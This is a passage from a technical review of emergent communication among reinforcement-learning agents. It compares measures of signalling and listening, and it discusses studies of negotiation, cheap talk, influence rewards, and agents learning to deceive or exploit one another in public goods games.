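The causal influence of communication avoids these errors because the experimenter changes the message and watches what happens. In a given game, let $\mu(m)$ be the probability that the sender sends $m$, and $\pi(a \mid m)$ the probability that the receiver takes action $a$ when the experimenter sets the message to $m$. Then

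$$CIC = \sum_m \mu(m) \sum_a \pi(a \mid m) \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid m)}{\sum_{m'} \mu(m')\,\pi(a \mid m')},$$

averaged over games. In the apple example, agent 2 acts the same way after either symbol, so $CIC$ is 0. In the matching example, it is 0.69 in every round.

The formula gives 0 if the sender always sends the same symbol in a given game, even if the receiver would have reacted to a different one. Weighting all symbols equally would avoid this. The formula also covers only the receiver's next action, so it misses effects on later behaviour.

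### Messages that match actions and change nothing

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents, each on its own reward, in games with a single decision. Before each decision, one agent sent a symbol and the other replied. Both agents saw the messages and both payoff tables. The games had two, four or eight actions per agent, with four, six or ten symbols.

When the payoffs stayed the same in every round, the agents never learned to communicate. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs tabulated in the background section, speaker consistency was 0 and the agents averaged 1.00 each, the reward for mutual defection. Speaker consistency was also 0 in Battle of the Sexes, where two agents want to meet but prefer different places. Agents there averaged 1.5, which is what they would get if they always met and used each place half the time. The agents failed to learn to communicate in both games,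 but they lost two thirds of the possible joint reward in the first and apparently none in the second.

Lowe and colleagues then drew new payoffs at random for every round, to make agents less certain what their partner would do. The table gives average reward, then speaker consistency.

| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.43; 0.20 | 1.63; 0.51 | 1.12; 0.54 |
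| Scrambled messages | 1.42; 0.20 | 1.60; 0.49 | 1.13; 0.60 |
| No training of the message output | 1.39; 0.17 | 1.65; 0.43 | 1.07; 0.69 |
| Separate network for messages | 1.41; 0.03 | 1.58; 0.12 | 1.12; 0.02 |

With normal training, the agents seemed to announce their next actions. Random messages score at most 0.016 for speaker consistency, and a score of 0.20 with two actions is close to the 80 per cent example above. But scrambling the messages throughout training left reward and speaker consistency about the same, so higher reward can't be why the agents learned to signal.

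The causal measure also found almost no listening. In 89 per cent of the two-action games it was within 2 per cent of its minimum, and with eight actions in 99.9 per cent. (The published values have a minimum equal to the logarithm of the number of symbols, where the formula above gives 0. The averages were 0.022, 0.005 and 0.000 above that minimum.)

The signalling came from the network's design. Each agent used one network for both actions and messages. To choose good actions, that network had to separate rounds by which action was best. The message output used the same features, so its symbols correlated with the actions even when the message output was untrained. When messages had a separate network, the correlation mostly disappeared.

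The agents would have gained little by listening. Lowe and colleagues trained another network to predict an agent's action, and it did about as well without the message as with it, because the payoff tables already contained the information. Agents also kept signalling when messages were scrambled in a repeated version of the game, where they remembered the last five rounds. These results might not apply to games in which the sender knows something the receiver can't see, but they show that speaker consistency alone is poor evidence of communication.

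### Silence between agents with the same reward

Conflicting interests are one possible reason that agents in a mixed-motive game ignore a channel. Researchers can study agents that share one reward to see how often a channel goes unused without such a conflict.

In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) explain why agents struggle to learn to communicate. A useful message brings the sender reward only if the receiver interprets it correctly and acts on it. Otherwise the sender learns not to send it again. The receiver, meanwhile, gains nothing from reading messages until they mean something. The agents therefore face a joint exploration problem, since one must learn what to send while the other learns how to interpret it.

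Foerster and colleagues give an example that works like the two-state game described earlier. Neither agent has anything to learn from while messages are random and the receiver ignores them.

Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, measured how much this can lower the success rate. Two simulated robot arms handle a shared object. Only one arm can see the target, and it can send one of four symbols per decision. Each figure is the average success rate over 25 training runs.

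| Channel | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.49 |
| Learned | 0.56 |
| Same four symbols, sent by a fixed rule | 0.94 |
| Learned, starting with a receiver trained on the fixed rule | 0.86 |

The learned channel was not significantly better than silence, even though four symbols were enough and the agents shared the same reward. When the receiver had already been trained to respond to messages, most senders learned to send useful ones. The agents could therefore use and keep a code, but usually couldn't develop one from scratch. The result with trained receivers overstates their benefit, because those agents also started with trained movements and had twice as much total training. Another algorithm for learning messages reached 0.69 without these advantages, significantly better than silence, so the size of the failure depends on the algorithm.

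An unused channel may also be unnecessary. In another of Chauhan and Bera's tasks, two humanoid robots carried an object by fixed handles and succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time without messages, because each could feel where the other was going. Researchers may also stop training too early. Chauhan and Bera mention a channel that looked like a failure at 0.38 but reached 0.98 by 13 million steps.

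Sometimes a channel goes unused because of how the training code is written. Pina and colleagues show that if each agent has a separate message network and learns only from its own observations and the messages it receives, training never updates that message network. They fixed this by also feeding each agent its own message.

### Getting the first messages started

Foerster and colleagues compared two ways of learning messages when all agents share a reward. In RIAL, an agent chooses a message as it would any other action and learns from the reward that follows. In DIAL, messages are continuous numbers during training, and the receiver's prediction error passes back through the message into the sender's network, so the sender learns directly how a different message would have reduced that error. After training, the program rounds the messages to bits.

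In one task, agents enter a room one at a time and can leave a switch on or off for the next visitor. With three agents, RIAL and DIAL both found the best solution within 5,000 episodes. With four agents, RIAL did no better than agents without a channel when each agent had its own network. In another task, two agents exchanged single bits to identify each other's handwritten digits, and only DIAL succeeded.

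DIAL uses centralized training, in which agents share information that they won't have after training. This suits a team, but it's a problem for research on individual reward because the sender learns to reduce the receiver's errors, which a selfish sender may have no reason to do. If joint reward rose among agents trained this way, the cause could be the training method rather than the channel.

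Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, kept the agents independent and added a term to what each one learns from. The signalling term encourages the sender to use all its symbols about equally often overall, but to choose less randomly in any given situation. The listening term rewards the receiver for

$$\sum_a \left| \pi(a \mid x) - \bar{\pi}(a \mid x') \right|,$$

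where $x$ is everything the receiver has seen and heard, $x'$ is the same history without the messages, and $\bar{\pi}$ is an estimate of how it would act without them. If messages raise its probability of going left from 0.5 to 0.9, and right is the only alternative, the sum is 0.8. Eccles and colleagues acknowledge that most ways of satisfying these terms don't earn much reward. The terms only get the channel into use, so that ordinary learning can then find a helpful code.

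They tested the terms in two tasks with a shared reward. In the first, the sender and the receiver each see a handwritten digit, and both earn 1 if the receiver names the sum. Without messages, the receiver can be right one time in ten. In the second, Treasure Hunt, one agent can find treasure at the bottom of a tunnel but not reach it, while the other can reach it but has to search. The sender has five symbols. Each setting had 50 runs. A run counted as successful if its reward was above 0.2 in the first task or above 13 in the second, where 13 was the highest reward in 50 runs without communication.

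| Added term | Digit sum: successful runs | Treasure Hunt: successful runs | Treasure Hunt: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| Listening | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

Without the added terms, agents with identical interests failed to communicate in every run of the digit task and most runs of Treasure Hunt. An influence reward for the sender, similar to the one Jaques and colleagues proposed, didn't help significantly in either task. Eccles and colleagues suggest that a sender in the digit task can influence its receiver with symbols unrelated to the digit the sender sees.

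They also tested listening directly by replacing the sender's messages with the symbol most closely linked to one tunnel. In a typical successful run, the receiver then reached that tunnel after 36 steps on average, compared with 101 normally.

The terms from Eccles and colleagues work better in some tasks than in others. In *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (2021), adding a channel brought ordinary learners no clear gain in two tasks. With the terms, the gain was 0.06 in one task and 0.55 in the other. The gains were larger, 0.27 and 0.81, when senders learned to transmit a compressed description of what they saw. In an easier task from Chauhan and Bera, agents with the terms succeeded 93 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for ordinary learners.

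Eccles and colleagues left open the question of mixed-motive games. They note that signalling and listening can both hurt an agent in these games by making it easier to exploit, although this may matter less if the terms that encourage them only serve to get communication started. Garrido-Merchán instead suggests a small penalty for sending messages, which can make informative messages the only equilibrium. But penalised messages are no longer cheap talk, so any gain would partly reflect the changed payoffs.

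### What a study needs to report

For a result to bear on individual against joint reward, a study should report at least the following:

- What each agent learns from, including any added terms, shared networks or error signals that pass between agents.
- Each agent's return as well as the joint reward, for agents trained from scratch with the channel, without it, and with scrambled messages.
- How many runs there were, how many failed or were left out, and whether any gain lasted as training continued.
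- What each agent could see without messages, since a channel can't reveal what the receiver already knows.
- A test of listening in which the experimenter changes the messages.
- Whether the same learners use the same channel when they share one reward. If they don't, their silence in a mixed-motive game is weak evidence of conflicting interests.

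## Two-player experiments with a learned channel

Most experiments on learned channels give all agents the same reward, including the representative studies in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) instead trained pairs of agents on a bargaining game under two kinds of reward, with and without a channel, so the effect of the channel can be compared with the effect of changing the reward.

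### Dividing a pool of items

The pool holds up to five items of each of three kinds. Each agent has a value between 0 and 10 for each kind, which its partner never sees. The agents take turns either accepting their partner's last proposal or making their own, which states how many items of each kind they want to keep. The partner would get the rest. Both get nothing if they run out of turns or if the accepted proposal asks for more items than the pool holds.

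The number of turns varied randomly between four and ten. If both agents knew which turn was last, the one making the final offer could demand almost everything, since its partner would get nothing by refusing.

Cao and colleagues compared four conditions. With no channel, agents had to accept or refuse each other's proposals without seeing them. A proposal channel made the proposals visible. A cheap-talk channel kept them hidden but let an agent send up to six symbols per turn, from a vocabulary of 11 with no initial meaning. The fourth condition had both channels. An accepted proposal fixed the rewards in every condition, so the proposal channel added no commitment and only let an agent see what it was about to accept.

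Selfish agents learned from their own reward and prosocial agents from the joint reward. The table gives joint reward as a fraction of the maximum, which is reached when each item goes to the agent that values it more. Each figure is an average over 20 training runs, with 128 test games per run. The last two rows come from additional runs in which agents always had ten turns available.

| Turns available | Agents | No channel | Cheap talk | Visible proposals | Both channels |
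|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Selfish | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Random | Prosocial | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Ten | Selfish | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Ten | Prosocial | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

In the random-length games, changing the reward raised the result by 0.18 without a channel. Cheap talk raised it by 0.04 for prosocial agents and lowered it by 0.02 for selfish ones. Selfish agents gained 0.10 from seeing each other's proposals.

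Cao and colleagues also trained classifiers to recover the agents' private values from their messages. In prosocial pairs, the classifiers got the second agent's values right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a baseline that saw no messages. They got the first agent's values right only 26 per cent of the time. Apparently the second agent had learned to report its values, and the first had learned to use them to work out a division. Selfish agents mostly repeated a single symbol, and the classifiers did little better than the baseline on their messages.

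### How much messages could have added

If each value is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10, an item is worth 5 on average to a given agent and 6.8 to whichever agent values it more. Any division that ignores the values then gets about 73 per cent of the best joint reward, whether one agent takes everything or each takes half. Selfish agents with hidden proposals did hardly better, scoring 0.75 and 0.77. With cheap talk, they swung between one agent taking all the items and the other doing so.

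A prosocial agent can do much better without knowing anything about its partner. It keeps the kinds of item it values above 5 and leaves the rest, which are worth 5 on average to the partner. This earns the pair 6.4 per item, or 93 per cent of the best possible. Prosocial pairs without a channel scored 0.95, so messages could add at most 0.05, and they added 0.04. Talk therefore had little effect among prosocial agents because this game requires little information once both want the same outcome. Selfish agents could have gained 0.23, but cheap talk did not improve their score.

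The remaining gain can be small, as in one published game between prosocial agents. The pool held 4, 5 and 1 items of three kinds, worth 1, 7 and 9 each to the first agent and 7, 0 and 10 each to the second. The first agent initially proposed to keep all five items of the second kind and the single item of the third, for a joint reward of 72. After its partner sent six symbols, it gave up the item of the third kind, which raised the joint reward to 73, the maximum.

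The ten-turn games complicate the comparison between talk and reward. In these games, cheap talk raised the selfish agents' score from 0.23 to 0.74, a far larger effect than in the random-length games. A division that ignores values would score about 0.74, so the channel may have helped the agents reach any deal rather than a good one. There was no control with scrambled messages, so the larger networks may also have helped.

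### A deal between selfish agents

Selfish agents that could see proposals did learn to bargain. In one published game, the pool held three kinds of items, in quantities of 5, 5 and 1. Agent A valued the three kinds at 8, 7 and 1, and agent B at 8, 3 and 2. A first asked for 3, 4 and 4, which was impossible because the pool held only one item of the third kind. B asked for 4, 2 and 0, A then asked for 3, 4 and 0, and B asked for 4, 1 and 0.

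If A accepts that last proposal, the rewards are

$$\text{B: } 4 \cdot 8 + 1 \cdot 3 = 35, \qquad\qquad \text{A: } 1 \cdot 8 + 4 \cdot 7 + 1 \cdot 1 = 37.$$

The total is 72 out of a possible 77. To reach 77, A would have to get all five items of the second kind and B the single item of the third. Either player could get the first kind.

B gave up one item of the second kind in its second proposal. This lowered B's reward by 3 and raised A's by 7, so the joint reward rose from 68 to 72, although neither agent had learned to value the total. Cao and colleagues found that proposals also became more efficient across games as bargaining went on. On average, both agents settled for less than their opening proposals would have given them.

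The benefit of prosocial training depends on both agents having it. Cao and colleagues also trained one agent against a community of ten, with either one or five prosocial members, and then tested it with the prosocial members. A selfish agent with a cheap-talk channel got at least 97 per cent of the most it could have earned. With visible proposals and one prosocial agent in the community, a selfish agent that moved first got 81 per cent, which rose to 96 per cent when it could identify its partners. As in the network experiments of Son and colleagues, knowing who a partner was made exploitation easier.

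The exact scores are less certain than they look in the table. ASAPP Research's *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2017), an unfinished reproduction of the paper's conference submission, found a different ranking for prosocial agents, who scored about 0.83 with cheap talk, at least 0.90 with no channel and about 0.96 with both channels. Selfish agents with both channels scored about 0.25 when training encouraged random behaviour more strongly, and at least 0.80 when it did so less. This evidence is informal, and some runs were still improving, but a gain of 0.04 from cheap talk looks small next to these differences.

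### Two targets on a circle

Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, built a simpler game that let them set the amount of conflict directly. The sender sees its target, a random point on a circle. The receiver's target lies $b$ degrees further around the circle, but the receiver sees neither target. The sender sends one symbol, the receiver picks a point, and each agent's loss is the angle between that point and its own target.

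If the symbols carry no information, each agent loses 90 degrees on average, or 180 in total. If the receiver picks any point on the shorter arc between the targets, the two losses add up to the arc's length, $b$, which is the smallest possible total. A fully informed receiver would pick its own target. This gives losses of 0 and $b$, so it is also best for the pair. Selfishness therefore lowers joint reward in this game only if it keeps the sender from passing on information.

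Noukhovitch and colleagues trained each agent on its own loss, without extra terms to encourage communication. They tested biases from 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 30, tried 100 combinations of settings for each, and reported the best, averaged over five runs. The agents communicated under partial conflict, but the total loss rose with the bias. At biases of 120 degrees or more, they transferred negligible information. A larger network could not explain the success at smaller biases, because the receiver had no other source of information about either target.

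These results show that selfish agents can learn to communicate in a single encounter, but not how often they will. Part of the decline also comes from the game itself, because even perfect communication saves the pair only $180 - b$ degrees, which is 150 at a bias of 30 and 60 at a bias of 120.

Noukhovitch and colleagues present the cut-off as confirmation of Crawford and Sobel's theory, but the connection is looser than that. Suppose the receiver answers each symbol with a fixed point on the circle. The sender chooses the symbol whose point is nearest its own target, so the targets that lead to a given point stretch halfway to the neighbouring points on either side. If the gap before the point is $g_-$ and the gap after it is $g_+$, the centre of this stretch lies $(g_+ - g_-)/4$ beyond the point. The receiver wants to pick a point $b$ beyond the centre, so it has no reason to change its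 answer only if

$$\frac{g_+ - g_-}{4} + b = 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad g_+ = g_- - 4b.$$

Each gap would have to be $4b$ smaller than the one before it. This can work on a line, but it is impossible on a circle for any $b > 0$, because the gaps come back to the first one. So no equilibrium in which the receiver gives fixed answers can convey information, even when the conflict is small.

The agents communicated at small biases anyway, so they were probably out of equilibrium. Noukhovitch and colleagues report that most runs never settled on one policy, although losses stayed low. The 120-degree cut-off therefore describes these learners and this channel, and doesn't follow from the equilibrium theory.

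### When the receiver gains at the sender's expense

Communication can leave one agent worse off even when the total loss is low. Noukhovitch and colleagues repeated the experiment with messages that were numbers rather than symbols. The sender learned the mean and variance of a bell curve and drew its message from it. Total losses were lower than with symbols, but at biases of 120 and 150 the receiver came close to its own target while the sender usually lost about as much as the bias. The sender would have lost only 90 if the messages had carried no information.

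Noukhovitch and colleagues use the word communication only when a transfer of information benefits both agents. If one agent benefits at the other's expense, they call it manipulation, a term from the study of animal signals. Here the receiver manipulated the sender by reading information that the sender would have been better off hiding. Joint reward can't distinguish communication from manipulation. The causal influence of messages can't either, because a receiver that exploits a sender still responds to the sender's messages.

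The next table shows this for a bias of 120, using idealized outcomes.

| Outcome | Sender's loss | Receiver's loss | Total | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 90 | 90 | 180 | 16,200 |
| Point halfway between the targets | 60 | 60 | 120 | 7,200 |
| Receiver's own target | 120 | 0 | 120 | 14,400 |

Noukhovitch and colleagues propose ranking training settings by the sum of squared losses, which favours an even split, to avoid selecting settings that lead to manipulation. They call this a heuristic. The table shows that exploitation still ranks above silence on this measure at this bias, so researchers also need to check whether each agent does better than it would without information.

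The manipulation also depended on the sender learning badly. A sender that always sent the same number would lose 90 degrees on average, so one that loses 120 or 150 could easily have done better. When Noukhovitch and colleagues had the sender learn the logarithm of the variance instead of the variance, the agents shared losses more evenly and did much better overall at 120 and 150 degrees. A technical detail of the sender's network thus determined whether the channel helped both agents or only one. This result also suggests that the conflict of interest at 120 degrees did not cause communication with symbols to fail.

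### Why the stronger negotiator kept quiet

Cao and colleagues gave two possible reasons why selfish agents did not learn to use cheap talk in the negotiation game. The agents' interests may have differed too much, and because they had no memory of earlier games, neither could punish the other for a misleading message. Noukhovitch and colleagues repeated the part of the experiment with selfish agents and explained the result differently.

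With visible proposals, Noukhovitch and colleagues also found a nearly even split. With hidden proposals and no channel, one agent took almost everything in both studies, but it was the second mover in the original and the first mover in the replication. The original pairs took 3.00 turns on average, which fits a routine where the first agent makes an offer, the second demands everything and the first accepts. With cheap talk, Cao and colleagues had found a roughly even, unstable split, but in the replication the first mover still took almost everything, as it had without a channel. Noukhovitch and colleagues worked with the original researchers for several weeks but could not reproduce the earlier result.

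Noukhovitch and colleagues replaced the symbols with a mask to test whether inventing a code was too hard for the agents. On each turn, an agent chose which of the three numbers in its proposal to show its partner. To reveal its proposals, an agent only had to learn to show all three numbers every time. The weaker agent tended to reveal its proposals, but the dominant one hid everything, and the division of items stayed the same. Hiding benefited the dominant agent, because visible proposals would have reduced its share to about half. They conclude that the dominant agent had learned not to communicate.

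They then changed how the game ended. In the original version, the second agent learned too easily to accept whatever the first proposed. Under the new rule, the game ended only when an agent made the same proposal its partner had just made. Without a channel, both agents did badly, since they had to find the same division without seeing each other's proposals, and a pool of 5, 5 and 1 has 72 possible divisions. With cheap talk, both earned more on average than without it, although learning was unstable and the total reward was low.

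The circle experiment is good evidence that agents can learn to communicate without sharing a reward or meeting repeatedly. The evidence from the negotiation game is weaker because a mask can only hide a proposal, whereas cheap talk can also misstate it. The mask shows that the dominant agent benefits from secrecy, but not that it could have developed a code from meaningless symbols given an incentive to communicate.

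The new ending rule also changed what the messages were for. Two agents that have to name the same division face a coordination problem, which cheap talk can help solve even if each still wants the larger share. Cheap talk also looks better under this rule partly because results without messages got worse. The total reward was still low, so it is unclear whether the pair earned more than the roughly 73 per cent available when one agent takes everything.

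The ten-turn results from Cao and colleagues also fit this explanation. Cheap talk helped selfish agents in those games, where they got 0.23 without it, but not in the random-length games, where one agent got nearly everything without it. In both studies, cheap talk helped selfish negotiators only when both did badly without it.

A study of language models found a similar result. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) reports that joint efficiency under competition rose from 18.0 to 63.2 per cent when pairs of models could talk before dividing resources, though these models did not have to learn a code first. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu and Subramanian (2025) instead let agents learn to make binding commitments to proposed plans.

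### Learners that do not settle

*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026), the newest theoretical study of a learned channel, uses the Crawford–Sobel game on a line, where the sender wants the receiver to choose a number higher than the true state by a bias $b$. The sender learns by Q-learning, with a separate estimate for each message in each state. The receiver knows the sender's current policy and always gives the best response to it, rather than learning by trial and error.

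When the two agents' interests coincide, this sender stops babbling. In 1,000 simulations with 21 possible states, each starting from uninformative messages, the agents always got at least 98 per cent of the gain available from full information. They never got all of it, because the receiver adjusts for the sender's random exploration. If a low state's usual message sometimes also comes from higher states, the receiver answers with a number that is a little too high. The sender can correct for this by exaggerating, and some states then share a message.

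Calvano and colleagues prove that learning does not settle on any equilibrium of the original game when the conflict of interest is larger than half the distance between neighbouring states. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the policies kept cycling. At any given time, the highest states shared one or a few messages, while each lower state had almost its own message. A sender in one of these lower states gains by using the message of a slightly higher state. As senders make this switch, the lowest message falls out of use, and the receiver increasingly treats it as uninformative. Senders in states near the middle then start using it, and the cycle continues.

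Despite this, the messages stayed informative, and both agents earned more on average than in the best equilibrium. This learner exceeds the limit that Garrido-Merchán applied to every architecture, because it never reaches an equilibrium. The sender keeps trying to exaggerate, but the receiver immediately corrects for each new exaggeration, so little information is lost.

The result depends heavily on that receiver, which knows much more than an independent learner would. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a receiver that adapts more slowly than the sender would make the messages less informative and might even reduce communication to babbling.

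Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, simulated two independent learners in the Crawford–Sobel game and found that they converged to equilibrium play. Messages became less informative as the bias grew, and at intermediate biases they conveyed about as much information as in the theory's best or second-best equilibrium. This is the closer test for two agents that each learn from their own reward, and the equilibrium limit described the outcome well.

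The speed at which exploration fades also matters, and its effect depends on whether the agents' interests agree. In the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, reducing exploration very slowly almost always led to full information when interests coincided, but lowered the sender's eventual reward when they conflicted. A designer who doesn't know how far two agents' interests diverge therefore can't choose one training schedule that is best in both cases.

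## Learned channels in groups facing a sequential social dilemma

In Cleanup and Harvest, each of the five agents sees only part of the map, so another agent could tell it that apples have appeared in the field, a patch is nearly bare, or nobody is cleaning the river. Each symbol reaches the other four agents at once, so a sender may gain from one agent's response and lose from another's. Jaques and colleagues ran the best-known test of a learned channel in these games.

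### Paying agents for influence

Each agent had one network with two outputs. One chose the agent's action in the game and learned only from the agent's own reward. The other chose the symbol that everyone else received at the next step. In the control group, the message output also learned only from the agent's own reward. In the main condition it learned from $\alpha e + \beta c$, where $e$ is the agent's reward from the game and $c$ is an influence reward. For agent $k$ at step $t$,

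$$c_t^k = \sum_{j \ne k} D_{KL}\left[\,p(a_t^j \mid m_{t-1}^k, s_t^j)\ \Big\|\ p(a_t^j \mid s_t^j)\right].$$

Here $m_{t-1}^k$ is the symbol that agent $k$ sent one step earlier, $s_t^j$ is what listener $j$ sees, and $a_t^j$ is what $j$ does. The first probability describes how $j$ acts after hearing that symbol. To get the second, the program keeps $j$'s situation fixed, replaces the symbol with others that $k$ might have sent, and averages $j$'s action probabilities over them. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}[p \| q] = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$ measures how much the two differ. The sender therefore receives more reward when the listener would have acted differently after a different symbol.

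Suppose a sender uses two symbols equally often, and a listener walks to the field with probability 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. Averaged over the symbols, the probability is 0.5, so either symbol earns the sender

$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.37.$$

In Harvest, the best weights were $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 4.8$. At those weights, influencing one listener this much adds as much to the message policy's reward as 1.8 apples.

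The influence reward, averaged over symbols, is the same quantity as the causal influence of communication described earlier, summed over listeners. These agents are therefore trained on the measure that would normally show whether anyone listens, and a high value after training doesn't show that the messages helped anybody. Computing the reward also requires access to each listener's policy, which agents with separate owners would rarely have.

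In Cleanup, the best setting was $\alpha = 0$, so the message policy was not rewarded for its own agent's apples. It therefore had no incentive to send a listener to the river just to get more apples for its own agent. This removes the conflict of interest that makes cheap talk hard to believe, so the Cleanup result provides little evidence about selfish senders.

### Final scores

Jaques and colleagues also tested the influence reward without a channel. In one version, agents could see each other's most recent actions, even outside their own view, and some earned the reward by influencing others through their actions. In another, each agent learned a model that predicted the others' actions and used it to estimate its own influence, so no agent needed access to another's policy. The table gives final joint reward.

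| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Plain actor-critic, no channel | 89 | 485 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence through visible actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through a learned model of others | 392 | 588 |

Joint reward roughly doubled when agents had both a channel and the influence reward. The control had the same network design but no influence reward, so comparing the two groups helps separate the effects. Jaques and colleagues give a learning curve for the control but no final score. In both games, agents with the influence reward earned significantly more than the control for most of training. The extra message output doesn't explain this difference, because both groups had it.

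The control agents' messages showed almost no coordination, meaning that an observer could infer almost nothing about one agent's next action from another agent's symbol. Cheap-talk theory would predict this for selfish agents, but it could also be a failure to learn. Jaques and colleagues did not test whether the same learners would use the channel if they shared a reward.

With the influence reward, agents matched their symbols to their own actions more consistently. Their symbols were also related to other agents' next actions, but only at steps where influence was at least average. An agent's influence was above its average in fewer than 10 per cent of steps. Jaques and colleagues interpret this pattern as selective listening. However, influence is high when a symbol changes the listener's action probabilities, so selecting those steps makes a relationship between symbols and actions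 very likely.

### Movement worked as well as messages

Scores with the explicit channel were 13 per cent lower than with visible actions in Cleanup and 11 per cent lower in Harvest, though with five runs per setting these differences may be noise.

In one Cleanup run, a single agent earned the influence reward through its actions. It moved only when it was going after an apple and otherwise stood still, while the others wandered as they waited for apples to grow. An agent that couldn't see the field, such as one at the river, could infer whether an apple had appeared from whether this agent was moving, which gave it one bit of information without a communication channel.

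The influence reward can also change behaviour when there is nothing to communicate. In a small test game, one agent is shut in a box, and another can either open it or keep eating from an endless supply of apples. After training, an agent without the influence reward never opened the box. An agent with the reward opened it in 88 per cent of episodes, because a freed agent acts very differently from a trapped one.

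All of these scores come from the best settings found in a random search. The influence methods had more settings to tune than the plain agents, including the weight on influence and, with a channel, the number of symbols, so they had more chances of a lucky high score. The influence agents kept their advantage when Jaques and colleagues averaged over the five best settings for each method, so luck is less likely to explain the whole gain. The Harvest scores also leave out runs in which an agent never learned to pick apples.

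The three influence methods differ more from each other than the channel method does from the plain agents. Their scores in Cleanup range from 166 to 392, compared with 89 for the plain agents. The learned model of others did best in Cleanup but worst of the three in Harvest. These two games are a weak basis for ranking the methods in general.

### Does influence mean that the listener benefits?

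Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages must help the listener. The listener isn't forced to respond, and it learns how to act only from its own game reward, so it should follow messages only if they help it earn more. They compared 100 combinations of settings and training runs, and found that agents that were influenced more also earned more individual reward. The correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest, so differences in influence account for about 45 per cent of the variation in individual reward in Cleanup and 12 per cent in Harvest.

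These correlations could also reflect how well each agent has learned overall. An agent that has learned little acts almost at random, so it neither responds to messages nor collects many apples. An agent that has learned well may do both, even if the messages contribute nothing to its reward. Training the same agents with scrambled messages would help distinguish the two explanations.

The argument itself also has a gap, because a message can be worth following on average and still mislead in many individual cases. A simple public goods game shows how. Two players each have 4 coins and choose whether to put them into a pot. The game multiplies the pot by a factor $f$ and divides it equally. Contributing changes a player's own reward by $4(f/2 - 1)$ and raises the other's by $2f$:

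| Factor | Contributor | Other player | Joint reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f = 0.5$ | −3 | +1 | −2 |
| $f = 3.5$ | +3 | +7 | +10 |

Suppose $f$ is 3.5 in 40 per cent of rounds and 0.5 in the rest, and only the sender sees it. Without messages, the listener keeps its coins, because contributing would lose it 0.6 on average. The sender gains in both cases if the listener contributes. Let it say "high" whenever $f$ is high and also in half of the low rounds. A listener that follows the message then gains

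$$0.4 \cdot 3 - 0.3 \cdot 3 = 0.3$$

per round, so it is right to listen. Yet three out of every seven "high" messages are false, and each costs the listener 3 and the pair 2. From an honest sender, the listener would have gained 1.2 per round.

A purely selfish sender would lie more and more often until the listener stopped responding. The influence reward gives it a reason to stop before that point, but doesn't quite reward honesty. If the listener always does what the message suggests, influence is highest when the sender uses both symbols equally often. In this example, that means lying in one of every six low rounds, which gives the sender an average influence reward of 0.69, compared with 0.67 if it always tells the truth.

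Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that their result may depend on repeated encounters, in which a liar loses influence over time. They also note that influencing others through actions can be uncooperative, but argue that messages avoid this problem. But an honest message that helps its listener can still hurt the group, for example by leading an agent in Harvest to the last apple of a patch.

### When some agents know more than others

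Learned channels can produce this kind of deception. In *Emergent Cooperation and Deception in Public Good Games*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2023) trained independent learners on a public goods game like the one above, with a new value of $f$ in each round. Some values made contributing wasteful, some created a social dilemma, and some made contributing the best choice for each agent. Some agents saw $f$ only with random noise added. Agents could send symbols with no fixed meaning before acting.

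Noise made agents less cooperative. When all agents were equally uncertain, the channel raised cooperation above the level agents reached without messages when they saw $f$ exactly. When only some were uncertain, the informed agents learned to use the channel to deceive and exploit the others. A later journal article on the same game, *Learning in public goods games* (2025), reports the same pattern.

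This is the clearest case in this section of a channel raising cooperation without a reward for helping others, but it has two complications. Orzan and colleagues added the training term of Eccles and colleagues that encourages agents to vary their symbols with what they see, so the agents had some help learning to communicate. They also divided each reward by the most an agent could have earned in that round. With two players, a loss of 3 at $f = 0.5$ then counts as 0.60, but a gain of 3 at $f = 3.5$ counts as only 0.21. An agent unsure which of these values applies would have to think the higher one about 74 per cent likely before contributing, instead of 50 per cent without the scaling. The scaling may therefore have caused some of the loss of cooperation that the channel reversed.

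Each round is also independent, so the game has no river to clean or stock of apples to protect. A message about $f$ helps an agent choose its action in the current round, whereas a message about the state of the river would have to change behaviour whose benefits come much later.

### Sharing plans, by choice or by rule

In *Communication in Decision Making*, Talamini, Medvet and colleagues studied agents that don't have to invent a language. Ten agents each use one of two resources, and an agent that wants to switch must state the same new preference at two steps in a row. The program fills in each message truthfully with the agent's current resource and its preference, and the agent learns only whether to send it. An agent can't state a false preference, but it can announce one and then change it. The others receive a total for each resource and don't learn who sent what, so no agent can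 build a reputation for honesty.

Each agent learned from its own reward in three settings. In the cooperative setting, agents earned more on a crowded resource. In the competitive setting, an agent alone on a resource earned 1 per step, and each additional agent reduced this by 0.2, so six or more agents on a resource earned nothing. In the mixed setting, rewards were highest when each resource had five agents.

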